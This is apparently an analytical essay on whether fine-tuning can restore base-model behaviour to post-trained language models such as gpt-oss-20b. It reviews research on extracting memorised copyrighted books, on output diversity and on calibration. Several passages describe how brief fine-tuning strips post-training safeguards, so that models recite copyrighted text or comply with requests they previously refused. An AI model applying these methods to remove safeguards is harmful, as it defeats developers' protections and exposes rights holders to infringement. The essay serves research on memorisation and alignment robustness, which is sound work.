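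VentureBeat describes some less formal tests. The model gave a wider range of responses than gpt-oss-20b and complied with requests that gpt-oss-20b refuses. Morris also tried six book excerpts, and the model reproduced passages from three of them word for word. The model is unlikely to have learned these passages from a sample of 20,000 web pages at such a low learning rate, so they were probably already in OpenAI's weights. But VentureBeat gives no result for the original gpt-oss-20b on the same excerpts, so it is hard to say how much of this ability the fine-tuning brought back.

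The gpt-oss-20b-base model retains some assistant behavior. It sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot if a prompt sets out a conversation with the labels "Human:" and "Assistant:". With the harmony template, it can still work through reasoning problems, though less well than before. Morris warns on the model card that the model will not function as a base model if people use the chat template.

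These results count at least partly against the early user's prediction, because the model regained fluent web prose after very little training. However, the prediction was about broad abilities and knowledge, and a model can write a convincing blog comment without knowing much.

### Is it a base model?

Morris announced that he had "basically reversed the alignment part of LLM training". A link to his announcement on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, described the model as "extracted". Two commenters objected, in a thread copied on frontpage. One of them, NitpickLawyer, wrote that the model was not a base model and that Morris had not extracted anything, but had made a fine-tune and used "all the wrong names for it".

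The other commenter, fallpeak, liked the work but also thought "base model" was the wrong description. Fallpeak said that instruction training teaches a model how the assistant character responds and gives it a strong tendency to treat any prompt as part of a conversation with that character. Fallpeak considered this tendency unusually strong in gpt-oss, and thought Morris's fine-tuning had removed it but left intact everything the model had learned about the character.

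One can write this as a mixture of two predictors:

$$p(v \mid c) = P(\text{chat} \mid c)\,p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid c) + P(\text{page} \mid c)\,p_{\text{page}}(v \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $v$ is a possible next token. Suppose $c$ is the first line of a recipe. In gpt-oss, $P(\text{chat} \mid c)$ might be 0.95, and the model starts acting as an assistant that has received a recipe. After training on FineWeb it might be 0.02, and the model carries on with the ingredients. (Both numbers are invented.) The training had no reason to change $p_{\text{chat}}$, because FineWeb contains few conversations with an assistant. When the prompt does look like a conversation, $P(\text{chat} \mid c)$ goes back up and the old assistant returns. A real network doesn't keep two separate predictors side by side, but this simplified picture fits what Morris saw.

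The chatbot behaviour after "Human:" and "Assistant:" is weaker evidence for fallpeak's claim than it seems. OpenAI's pretraining data runs to June 2024, by which time the web contained many ChatGPT transcripts, so the true base model would probably respond as an assistant after those labels too. Habits specific to gpt-oss, such as citing OpenAI's policies when it refuses, would be stronger evidence.

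The harmony template is better evidence. OpenAI taught the model to reason in separate channels during post-training, so a model fresh from pretraining should not be able to do it. gpt-oss-20b-base still can, so the post-training is still there, unless OpenAI included harmony conversations in pretraining, much as Qwen trained its chat tokens before releasing Qwen3.5-9B-Base. OpenAI does say that it used the harmony tokenizer at every stage of training, but this only means that the special tokens were in the vocabulary from the start. The pretraining text may never have contained them.

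Morris answered the critics by narrowing his claim. He told VentureBeat that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error", but not its weights.

Morris was right to give up any claim to have recovered the original weights. His correction didn't change the experts in 21 of the 24 layers, and those experts hold about 16.7 billion of the model's 20.9 billion parameters. So at least 80% of the parameters in gpt-oss-20b-base have exactly the values that OpenAI released, after post-training and rounding to 4 bits. The model doesn't contain the values those parameters had at the end of pretraining, except where post-training and rounding happened to leave one unchanged.

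The claim about the distribution is harder to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI can measure the error. It should also be limited to plain text, because gpt-oss-20b-base almost certainly behaves differently from OpenAI's base model on prompts in the harmony format. NitpickLawyer is right that the method is fine-tuning, but fine-tuning could in principle bring a model's probabilities very close to those of the original base.

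### Recovery or new learning

Neither the model card nor VentureBeat's report gives a log loss for gpt-oss-20b-base, before or after the fine-tuning. A fair comparison would measure log loss per byte on web text from outside FineWeb, for both gpt-oss-20b-base and a public base model of similar size. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base is a reasonable choice, with 3 billion active parameters to gpt-oss-20b's 3.6 billion. The results would show whether gpt-oss-20b-base predicts text about as well as a base model should, or only writes in the right style.

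Morris also published no measurements of output diversity or calibration. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives tokens match how often they occur, so that tokens given a 70% chance appear about 70% of the time. Post-training can damage both properties without making the text less fluent, so someone reading nine samples would not notice the damage.

A low log loss on FineWeb would still not prove that Morris had recovered OpenAI's base model, because a lower loss could mean a worse recovery. Suppose the real base model would score 2.40 and the fine-tuned model scores 2.35 (both figures are invented). The fine-tuned model then predicts FineWeb better, but only because it was trained on FineWeb pages and now fits them more closely than the base model does.

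This is a real possibility for gpt-oss because the original base model may not have written like the web at all. VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* quotes kalomaze, a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, who guessed that OpenAI had pretrained mostly on synthetic data (text written by other models), perhaps to avoid copyright problems. Kyle Corbitt, an independent developer, also thought the training data was mainly synthetic. He thought this explained why the models were great at the tasks they had trained on and bad at everything else. Some users suggested that there had never been a separate base model.

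OpenAI's account of separate training stages contradicts that last suggestion. OpenAI says only that the pretraining text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. If most of that text was synthetic, OpenAI's base model might continue a line of text in a style closer to a textbook than a blog comment. In that case, the more closely Morris's model imitated web pages, the less it would resemble OpenAI's base model.

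However, the fine-tuning run was far too short to teach a network to write. A model trained from scratch on 24,000 web pages would barely produce coherent sentences. So the grammar, the facts and the general sense of what a comment section looks like must already have been in gpt-oss-20b, and the three recited book excerpts suggest that some specific text was too. The fine-tuning could more easily have changed how often the model uses each style. Probably the abilities were mostly recovered from gpt-oss-20b, while the mix of styles comes at least partly from FineWeb.

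One way to separate the two would be to test the model on text that FineWeb hardly contains, such as code or languages other than English. If a short training run on English web pages also made gpt-oss-20b much better at predicting Polish news articles, the improvement could hardly come from newly learned Polish.

Some Polish results exist, but they measure accuracy on tasks, and a post-trained model can get tasks right without predicting ordinary Polish text well. CodeSOTA's *gpt-oss-20b-base* page lists scores from the Open PL LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on tasks in Polish. Morris's model averages 48.9%, in 138th place. It scores 85.6% on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test where guessing would get 25%, but only 26.4% on a test of emotional understanding. Twenty thousand mostly English pages can't have taught it to read Polish, so it must have kept that ability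 from OpenAI's training. CodeSOTA doesn't list the original gpt-oss-20b's scores alongside these, so the page doesn't show whether Morris's fine-tuning raised or lowered the scores.

### The larger model and the missing control

Morris worked only on gpt-oss-20b. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, needs more memory, but hardware isn't an obstacle to using the same method on it. *TAPIOCA* (2026), a paper on removing layers from language models, fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with rank-16 LoRA on eight A100 GPUs, which are older and slower than the ones Morris used. It applied LoRA to both the attention layers and the experts, and trained for one pass through 10,000 examples. These were in the harmony format, so the experiment doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b would go back to writing web text as readily as the smaller model did.

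*TAPIOCA* also kept its correction in a separate file, because adding it to the weights would have meant expanding the 4-bit experts. Someone who made a base-like version of gpt-oss-120b could do the same and publish only the correction, a small file that anyone could load on top of OpenAI's released weights.

A larger version would still have no original base model to compare with. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try the method next on instruct models that don't reason, such as Qwen's. Several Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B, would provide the control that gpt-oss lacks, since both their base and post-trained checkpoints are public. A researcher could train the post-trained checkpoint for the same 1,500 steps, then measure how far its probabilities on any text still were from those of the real base model.

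## Tests of whether memorised text comes back

Unlike gpt-oss, several models have a public base checkpoint, and memorised text is one of the easiest things to compare across checkpoints. A large model trains on some documents so many times that it can later reproduce long passages word for word. If a passage comes from a published book, the tester knows the exact correct output and can score the model's version word by word. The tester can also keep the book out of the fine-tuning data.

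A long verbatim match is also very unlikely to occur by chance. If a model that has never trained on a certain novel gives each actual next word a probability of about 1 in 20 (an invented figure), its chance of producing a particular run of 50 words is $20^{-50}$, or about 1 in $10^{65}$. The book excerpts that gpt-oss-20b-base reproduced are therefore better evidence of recovery than its fluent blog comments.

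### Early evidence from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of prompting the model behind ChatGPT that made it write like a web page instead of a chatbot. Some of this text was copied from its training data. With ordinary extraction methods, the model had seemed to have memorised almost nothing and looked 50 times more private than any earlier model.

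To check, they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from direct quotations, newly written news articles never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the older data, so they doubled that figure to be safe. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples with $200 of queries. The new prompt made the model emit training data 150 times as often as earlier methods had, and three times as often as the base model did. A method can therefore draw out more memorised text than the base model produces, so frequent recitation alone doesn't show that a model has become like its base again.

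The team later used fine-tuning instead of a special prompt. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that this turned production models back into raw text completers, much as Morris later did with gpt-oss-20b, and again extracted memorised passages of 50 tokens or more. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the fine-tuned models still recited less than a pretrained baseline. OpenAI has not published these models' weights, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the checkpoints themselves.

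### Measuring how much of a book comes back

Liu and colleagues measured how much of one particular book a model could reproduce, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted snippets from anywhere in the training data. Liu and colleagues cut the book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise each excerpt in about half as many words. The model under test received each summary with the author's name and a target length, and wrote the excerpt 100 times. The prompt contained none of the book's text except any phrases the summary reused.

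Their score is called book memorisation coverage, or bmc@5. The scoring program looks for every run of five or more consecutive words that a generated text shares with the book, and marks those words in the book as covered. It compares each text with the whole book, because models sometimes recite a different part from the one in the summary. It then unmarks any run of five or more words that also appears in the prompt, since the model could have copied it from there, and drops whatever fragments are now shorter than five words. Over all generated texts,

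$$\text{bmc@5} = 100 \times \frac{\text{words of the book still marked}}{\text{all words of the book}}.$$

As a small example, take an invented book of 20 words: "The ferry left at dawn and nobody on the pier waved because the fog had already swallowed the whole town." The summary in the prompt includes the sentence "By then the fog had already swallowed the houses." Suppose the model produces four texts:

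- "The ferry left at dawn and everyone cheered" matches the first six words of the book, which count.
- "But nobody on the pier waved because of the rain" matches the next six, from "nobody" to "because", which also count.
- "We turned back because the fog had already swallowed the harbour" matches seven words, but six of them are in the prompt. Only "because" is left, so the match adds nothing.
- "She loved the whole town" matches only three words in a row, which is too few.

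The first 12 of the 20 words are covered, which gives a bmc@5 of 60, but no single text matched more than seven words in a row. A high score therefore measures how much a patient user could piece together from many attempts. Someone who asks once would get much less, so Liu and colleagues separately report the longest passage from a single attempt.

Five-word matches can occur by chance, since phrases such as "at the end of the" appear in almost every novel. More attempts produce more chance matches. A 100,000-word novel split into 400-word excerpts gives 250 prompts, and 100 texts of similar length for each prompt add up to about 10 million words, which will match some of the novel by accident. To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues scored texts that fine-tuned models had written for one book against an unrelated book. The average score was 11.1, so a score of about 10 is no evidence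 of memorisation. Two unrelated published books, compared directly, scored only 0.9.

The summaries could also leak information about the excerpts, because they keep the order of events and many of the names. Liu and colleagues checked whether excerpts with more revealing summaries produced longer recitations. They found almost no relationship across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, with every correlation within 0.09 of zero.

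### Two tests with a public base

Meta published both the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so Liu and colleagues could follow the same books through three stages. The base model's coverage reached 92.0. The instruct model's coverage ranged from 10.5, which is close to chance, to 24.5, depending on the book. Fine-tuning on one author's novels raised coverage to between 49.7 and 80.3.

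If $B$, $I$ and $F$ are the scores of the base, instruct and fine-tuned models on one book, the share of the lost coverage that came back is

$$\frac{F - I}{B - I}.$$

The ranges put limits on this share. It would be lowest for a book with the highest base score, the highest instruct score and the lowest score after fine-tuning, which gives $(49.7 - 24.5)/(92.0 - 24.5)$, or 37%. So at least 37% of the loss was reversed on every book. For the book on which the base model scored 92.0, the share was at most $(80.3 - 10.5)/(92.0 - 10.5)$, or 86%, and at least 11.7 points of coverage were still missing. The share could be higher for a book on which the base model scored lower. Correcting all three scores for the same level of chance matches would not change the shares.

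These percentages compare only amounts of text, but the fine-tuned model and the base probably reproduce mostly the same passages. Liu and colleagues compared three models from different companies and found that they reproduced nearly the same words from a book. The overlap between models was 90–97% of the overlap between two halves of a single model's own attempts. If unrelated models overlap this much, two checkpoints of one model probably do too.

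Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using public-domain books from Project Gutenberg. They gave the model 500 tokens from a book and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the next 30 in the book. Their main score was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores word order, so it is a looser test than bmc@5.

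The base model scored well on five of nine books and reproduced the median passage of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* perfectly. The instruct model scored close to noise on all nine. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned the instruct model on passages from 43 other Gutenberg books, using LoRA on a single GPU. After 500 examples, its scores on the same five books had largely recovered, with *Alice* at about 0.9. The longer run of 1,000 examples used only about 530,000 tokens of text, a small fraction of what Morris used, although the learning rate was a hundred times his.

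The fine-tuned model did not reproduce the other four books. Volunteers had added two of them to Project Gutenberg after Llama's training cutoff, and the other two are so obscure that they had two ratings between them on Goodreads, a book review site. The base model also scored poorly on all four. These books are a useful control, because if fine-tuning had simply made the model better at guessing how old books continue, their scores should have risen too.

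The team also gave the base model the same fine-tuning, and its scores hardly changed. If anything, they fell slightly with 500 examples. So the fine-tuning taught the model nothing new about these books, and the instruct model must have improved because the fine-tuning undid something that post-training did.

What post-training did is less clear. Ma and colleagues describe it partly as deliberate safeguards against reciting training data. But an instruct model may also fail to continue a page of *Alice* because it treats the page as a user's message and writes a reply. The mixture of a chat predictor and a web-page predictor that fits Morris's results would fail in the same way without any safeguard. Either way the text is still in the weights, but under the second explanation, post-training would make recitation much less common even if the developer made no effort to prevent it.

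### Which training text brings it back

Liu and colleagues ran their largest experiments on GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, without a base model for comparison. They tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 and never produced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. That average is below the 11.1 that fine-tuned models get by chance, probably because assistant prose shares fewer phrases with novels. A few points of the gains after fine-tuning may therefore come from writing more like a novel.

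The rest is too large for that explanation. For 30 of the books, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on other books by the same author, and average coverage was 35.2. For the remaining 51, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on other authors, and average coverage was 48.5. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's coverage of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* from 7.9 to 91.9, and the fine-tuned model reproduced 467 words of *The Hunger Games* in a single attempt.

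The two groups contain different books, and the second has more bestsellers, which would explain why training on the wrong author worked better. Coverage rises with a book's popularity (the rank correlation with its number of Goodreads ratings is 0.70), presumably because popular books appear more often in training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors for five test books, the scores barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 and an average difference of 3%. How much text comes back depends mainly on the book being recovered and very little on which novelist's work is used for training.

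Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought back about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories, in the same format and number as the Murakami examples, raised coverage only slightly and brought back almost no long passages, so practice at turning summaries into prose is not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data has to overlap with the pretraining data, because Woolf's novels are almost certainly in the models' pretraining corpora and the synthetic stories are not.

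This is plausible, but the control changes two things. The synthetic stories were probably absent from pretraining, and they also read like the output of a language model. Training an assistant on model-written prose puts little pressure on it to change its usual style, whether or not it has seen the stories before. Training on human-written novels published after the model's training cutoff would separate the two explanations. If they worked as well as Woolf, the data would only need to resemble pretraining text, not to have been part of it. The comparison also covers only one test book. For someone trying to recover a withheld base model, the difference may not matter much, because web pages and old novels are easy to get and satisfy both conditions.

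Liu and colleagues cite as support a finding about replay, which means mixing generic pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Developers usually do this to stop a model from forgetting old skills, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve the skill being taught. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then fine-tuned them on a little mathematics, code or instruction data. Without replay, the models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much of the new data to reach the same loss. In a larger test, replaying general web text while training Llama 3.1 8B on Basque raised its accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%.

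Liu and colleagues take this to mean that replay reactivates knowledge from pretraining. Kotha and Liang didn't test recall of memorised text, however. Their own explanations are that replay slightly reduces an instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning and that it may keep the model from overfitting to a small set of examples. Neither explanation requires stored text to become accessible again, so the finding is at most indirect support for Liu and colleagues' account. Replay also helped without the original pretraining data. Meta hasn't released Llama's, so Kotha and Liang used a public dataset instead, as Morris did with FineWeb.

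### Suppressed, but only partly recovered

The Llama experiments are strong evidence that post-training mostly suppresses memorised text rather than erasing it. A few hundred passages from other books can't contain the wording of *Alice*, so that wording must have survived in the instruct model's weights. The same reasoning applies to the hundreds of consecutive words that GPT-4o reproduced after training on Murakami.

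The experiments don't show whether all the memorised text survived. Some of the missing coverage in Llama 3.1 405B may be lost, since post-training changes the weights and could permanently damage a few passages. But the right prompt, more attempts or better training data might recover more. Nasr and colleagues found that the number of attempts can even change which model seems to have memorised more. At first the open model Pythia 1.4B produced more distinct pieces of training data than GPT-Neo 6B, a larger open model. With many more queries, Pythia produced fewer new passages and GPT-Neo overtook it. A recovery score after 100 attempts is therefore a minimum estimate of how much text can be recovered.

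A post-trained model that recites memorised text again is also far from being a base model. Ma and colleagues trained their model inside the chat template, with a system prompt describing a helpful assistant that has an incredible memory, and the result was still a chat assistant, but one that recites books on request. Liu and colleagues' models learned to turn summaries into prose, which they probably did differently from a base model. A base model given the start of a page normally continues that page, whereas these models seem to jump to a memorable passage on a similar theme. Among GPT-4o's recited passages of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts led to the same excerpt.

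These are cases of capability recovery, in the terms used for gpt-oss. They suggest that much of what a withheld base model memorised can be recovered from the post-trained checkpoint, but they don't measure how well the recovered model predicts ordinary text or how varied its output is.

The amounts may also differ for gpt-oss. Llama 3.1 405B has about 19 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) finds that smaller models generally memorise less. It also finds that models of similar size from different developers memorise the same book to different degrees, even when all were probably trained on it. If OpenAI filtered copyrighted books out of the pretraining data or relied heavily on synthetic text, as some developers guessed, gpt-oss may have memorised few novels.

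This makes a failure to recover text hard to interpret when the base model is withheld. Ma and colleagues tested the base model too, so they could tell that Llama had never memorised their four unrecovered books to any useful extent. A researcher who failed to get the same books out of gpt-oss-20b wouldn't know whether post-training had erased them, the fine-tuning had been too weak, or OpenAI's base model had never memorised them.

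### Copies in the weights

Whether a model can reproduce books matters in court. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that their results contradict such claims. If they are right, a developer can't avoid the legal problem by releasing only the post-trained checkpoint, because it contains much of the same text as the base model.

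Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training text can affect where an author can sue. Copyright is territorial, so a British court can't hear a claim about copying that happened only during training in the United States. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales found no infringement in the UK from the image generator Stable Diffusion because the model did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues infer that evidence of stored copies could have supported a different result. On that argument, anyone who distributes weights containing a book, whether as a base model or an assistant, also distributes a copy of the book in every country where people can download them.

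This is the authors' legal argument, and courts may not accept it. A defendant could reply that a model is not much like a copy of a novel if someone must fine-tune it and then sample 100 texts per summary. This reply is more convincing for books with a coverage of 25 than for *Coraline* at 92. Results also vary from book to book within a single model. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* points out that such differences could make it harder for authors to sue as a class, since class members must be in largely similar situations. Most authors can't afford to sue alone, so the variation could help developers.

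The choice of checkpoint could matter more for fair use, the American defence that permits some copying without a licence. In 2025, courts accepted this defence for the training of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, and Liu and colleagues stress that neither case had evidence of outputs that reproduced the authors' books. The US Copyright Office has written that copying whole works for training counts less against a developer with effective safeguards against reciting them. A post-trained model recites far less than its base when simply asked to, so a developer could present withholding the base as one such safeguard.

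Releasing only the post-trained checkpoint would be a weak safeguard if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can remove much of its effect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also check outputs before users see them. Even after fine-tuning, Gemini often returned an empty response with a notice that it had been about to recite a named book. Nobody can impose such a filter on people who have downloaded the weights, whether of gpt-oss-20b or, if it were released, its base model.

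## Tests of whether varied output and text prediction come back

Most prompts, unlike a request to recite a memorised passage, have many acceptable answers, and base models usually give a wider range of them than assistants do. Base models also assign more accurate probabilities to ordinary text. A model that can recite *Alice* again may have regained neither property, so each needs its own test.

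### How to score variety

Counting distinct words is a poor measure of variety, because a model can put the same content into many different wordings. Researchers therefore usually compare meanings. They use an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. If a model answers one prompt $K$ times and the answers have embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$, their average distance is

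$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of distinct answers. One arranges them in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and computes

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

The result is 1 if all the answers are the same and $K$ if they are all unrelated.

Suppose a user asks four times for a name for a grey cat and gets "Smokey", "Smokey", "Ash" and "Ash". If the embedding model treats the two names as unrelated, two of the six pairs of answers have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so $D$ is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. If the model instead gives "Smokey" three times and "Ash" once, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the Vendi score to 1.75, because the second name is now rarer. Real answers to one prompt share a topic, so the distances between them are usually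 much smaller than 1.

Both scores count any difference between outputs, so four unrelated strings of gibberish would get the maximum. Two models can also have the same score while giving entirely different answers.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks these scores through the post-training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints: the base model, three successive stages of Think, three of Instruct (the ordinary assistant), and six models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times on 15 tasks, from summaries and programming to short stories and contested moral questions. The researchers removed any written-out reasoning before scoring, so the scores cover only the final answers.

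The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers to 1.8. These figures slightly understate the loss, because the team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, and the base model gives more varied text at its recommended setting of 1.0.

The post-trained models' wording did not become more uniform in the same way. On story prompts, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so Think was telling much the same story in different words. A language model judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

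Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in Think, removing 62% of the base model's variety. Its training examples were 2.3 million worked solutions generated by just two other models. Instruct lost 38% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points in preference training.

The six models post-trained with only reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models had also changed much less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. OpenAI used both supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, so we can't tell from the Olmo results which of them narrowed its output more.

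### Switching off the reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format could be narrowing its answers. If so, a user could get the variety back without any training. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model had to answer at once. They conclude that variety did not return on any task.

The distance rose considerably on the three summarisation tasks but changed by less than 0.06 in either direction on the other 12. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But those summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred them to a human-written reference 38% of the time with reasoning and only 12.5% without. So in most cases the narrowing is in the weights, and where variety did come back, much of it may have been variety among bad summaries.

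The scores generally count variety among wrong answers too. A base model that gets half its sums wrong gets them wrong in many different ways, and losing those answers is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recomputed the distance for correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, a test of following exact formatting instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the variety that post-training removed there was in programs that didn't work.

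Varied correct answers are useful when someone samples a model many times and takes a majority vote. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and one of the models trained only by reinforcement learning both got about 49% right on a single attempt. The reinforcement learning model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 attempts raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think.

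### An accidental recovery test

The Allen Institute accidentally tested whether lost variety can return when it built Olmo 3 Instruct. It started from the Think checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, which had already lost 62% of its variety, rather than from the base model. It then trained that checkpoint on 2.2 million examples without written-out reasoning, drawn from a broader set of sources. This regained a median of 40% of the lost variety.

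The median hides a very wide range. The share regained on each task is the rise from the Think checkpoint to the retrained one, divided by the gap between the Think checkpoint and the base:

| Task | Base model | Think after supervised fine-tuning | After retraining for Instruct | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 89% |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 85% |
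| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 71% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 40% |
| PRISM (contested questions) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 13% |
| Short stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 12% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 1% |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 | −18% |

By the same calculation, retraining regained 87% of the variety among correct answers on algebra, 92% on geometry and 51% on GSM8K. The gains on mathematics were therefore not only the return of wrong answers, although accuracy on algebra fell from 76% to 56%. Dropping the reasoning doesn't explain the regained variety either. With its reasoning switched off, the Think checkpoint also got 56% of the algebra problems right, but its correct answers were only about half as varied as those of the retrained model.

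The retraining therefore reversed much of the narrowing on at least some tasks. It is less clear whether any of the base model's own distribution returned, because the new examples came from several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the retrained model may have picked up its variety from them. This would also explain why it regained so little on stories and contested questions, where assistants tend to give similar answers. Recovery fine-tuning on web pages, which have far more authors, might do better with stories, but nobody tried that here. The retraining also used about 90 times as many examples as the 24,000 text sequences Morris used for gpt-oss-20b. The gains didn't last through the next stage, preference training, which cut the distance on TruthfulQA from 0.327 to 0.158.

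### Copying layers back from the base

Someone who has the base model can restore variety to a post-trained model without any training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) replaces a set of consecutive layers in the post-trained model with the corresponding layers of the base, without changing the model's size or speed.

They choose the layers by testing the model on prompts such as a request for a random whole number from 0 to 5, with nothing else in the reply. The quality score is the total probability the model gives to the six valid digits. The variety score is the entropy of its choice among them, which is highest when all six are equally likely. A model that puts 95% on "3" and 1% on each of the other digits has perfect quality and almost no variety. A program tries every possible run of layers, discards those that cut the quality score by more than a tenth, and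 keeps the one with the most variety. The search took an hour or less on one A100 GPU.

This procedure selected six layers for Llama 3.1 8B, 11 for Gemma 2 9B and 16 for Qwen2.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues report that the hybrids produced substantially more varied stories, factual answers and mathematical solutions, with little loss of quality. If so, changes in only part of the network cause much of the narrowing.

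The method can't be used on gpt-oss because OpenAI hasn't published the base model's layers. Morris's gpt-oss-20b-base can't replace them because most of its weights are the ones OpenAI released, so copying those would change nothing. Zhang and colleagues compare the method with averaging the weights of the base and post-trained checkpoints, which also requires the base. Without the base, anyone who wants the same increase in a capable assistant's variety must train for it, which takes more compute than copying layers.

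### Training a model to be random

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 post-trained models, including gpt-oss-20b, to sample numbers from named distributions, without using any base model. Each of the 1,988 training prompts asks for one random number from a distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. One version trained the model on the correct probability of every possible next token in the number, and the other trained it on numbers drawn at random from the distribution. Both used rank-16 LoRA on the attention layers, and the first took less than 15 minutes per model on four A100s.

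The training carried over to ordinary words. On 102 requests such as "Name a random city", the released gpt-oss-20b gave 36 distinct answers per 100 attempts, while the fine-tuned versions gave 73 and 77.

The fine-tuned models also became less useful. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, sorts ten answers to each prompt into groups by meaning and gives credit only for new answers that a scoring model rates well. On requests from real users, the first version of the training raised the number of groups from 4.9 to 8.6. But the overall usefulness score for gpt-oss-20b fell from 3.79 to 2.18 with that version and to 2.62 with the other. When asked to recommend a car, one fine-tuned model suggested a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer". In another test, models must write medical multiple-choice questions in a fixed format. The released model always got the format right, but the fine-tuned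 versions did so only 21% and 35% of the time.

This trade-off isn't inevitable, since usefulness rose for eight of the 12 models, including Qwen3-14B, which went from 3.39 to 4.10. gpt-oss-20b had the highest score of the 12 before training, so its score had more room to fall.

A model's output can become much more varied without returning to the base model's behavior. A few minutes of training on random numbers provides no information about how OpenAI's base model would have distributed its answers over cities or cars. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss gives more varied output than the released version, that alone is hardly evidence that it has become more like its base.

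### Predicting text after instruction tuning

Log loss on human text is harder to improve by accident, because a model must put its probability in the right places. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare it with the model's entropy. For a model $p$,

$$H = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\ln p(x)].$$

Entropy measures how improbable a model's own output is, on average, under the model's predictions, and log loss measures the same thing for text that people wrote. Cao and colleagues call a model calibrated if the two are equal.

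Suppose that after "It was a", human writers continue with "cold" 50% of the time, "long" 30% and "quiet" 20% (all figures are invented). A perfect base model gives those same probabilities, and its entropy and log loss are both 1.03. A post-trained version gives 90%, 8% and 2%. Its entropy drops to 0.38 because it puts most of its probability on "cold". Its log loss rises to 1.59 because half the time people write a word to which it gave a probability of 8% or less.

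Cao and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on Wikipedia articles, short stories and code. Instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy and raised their log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Sampling a base model at a lower temperature has a similar effect.

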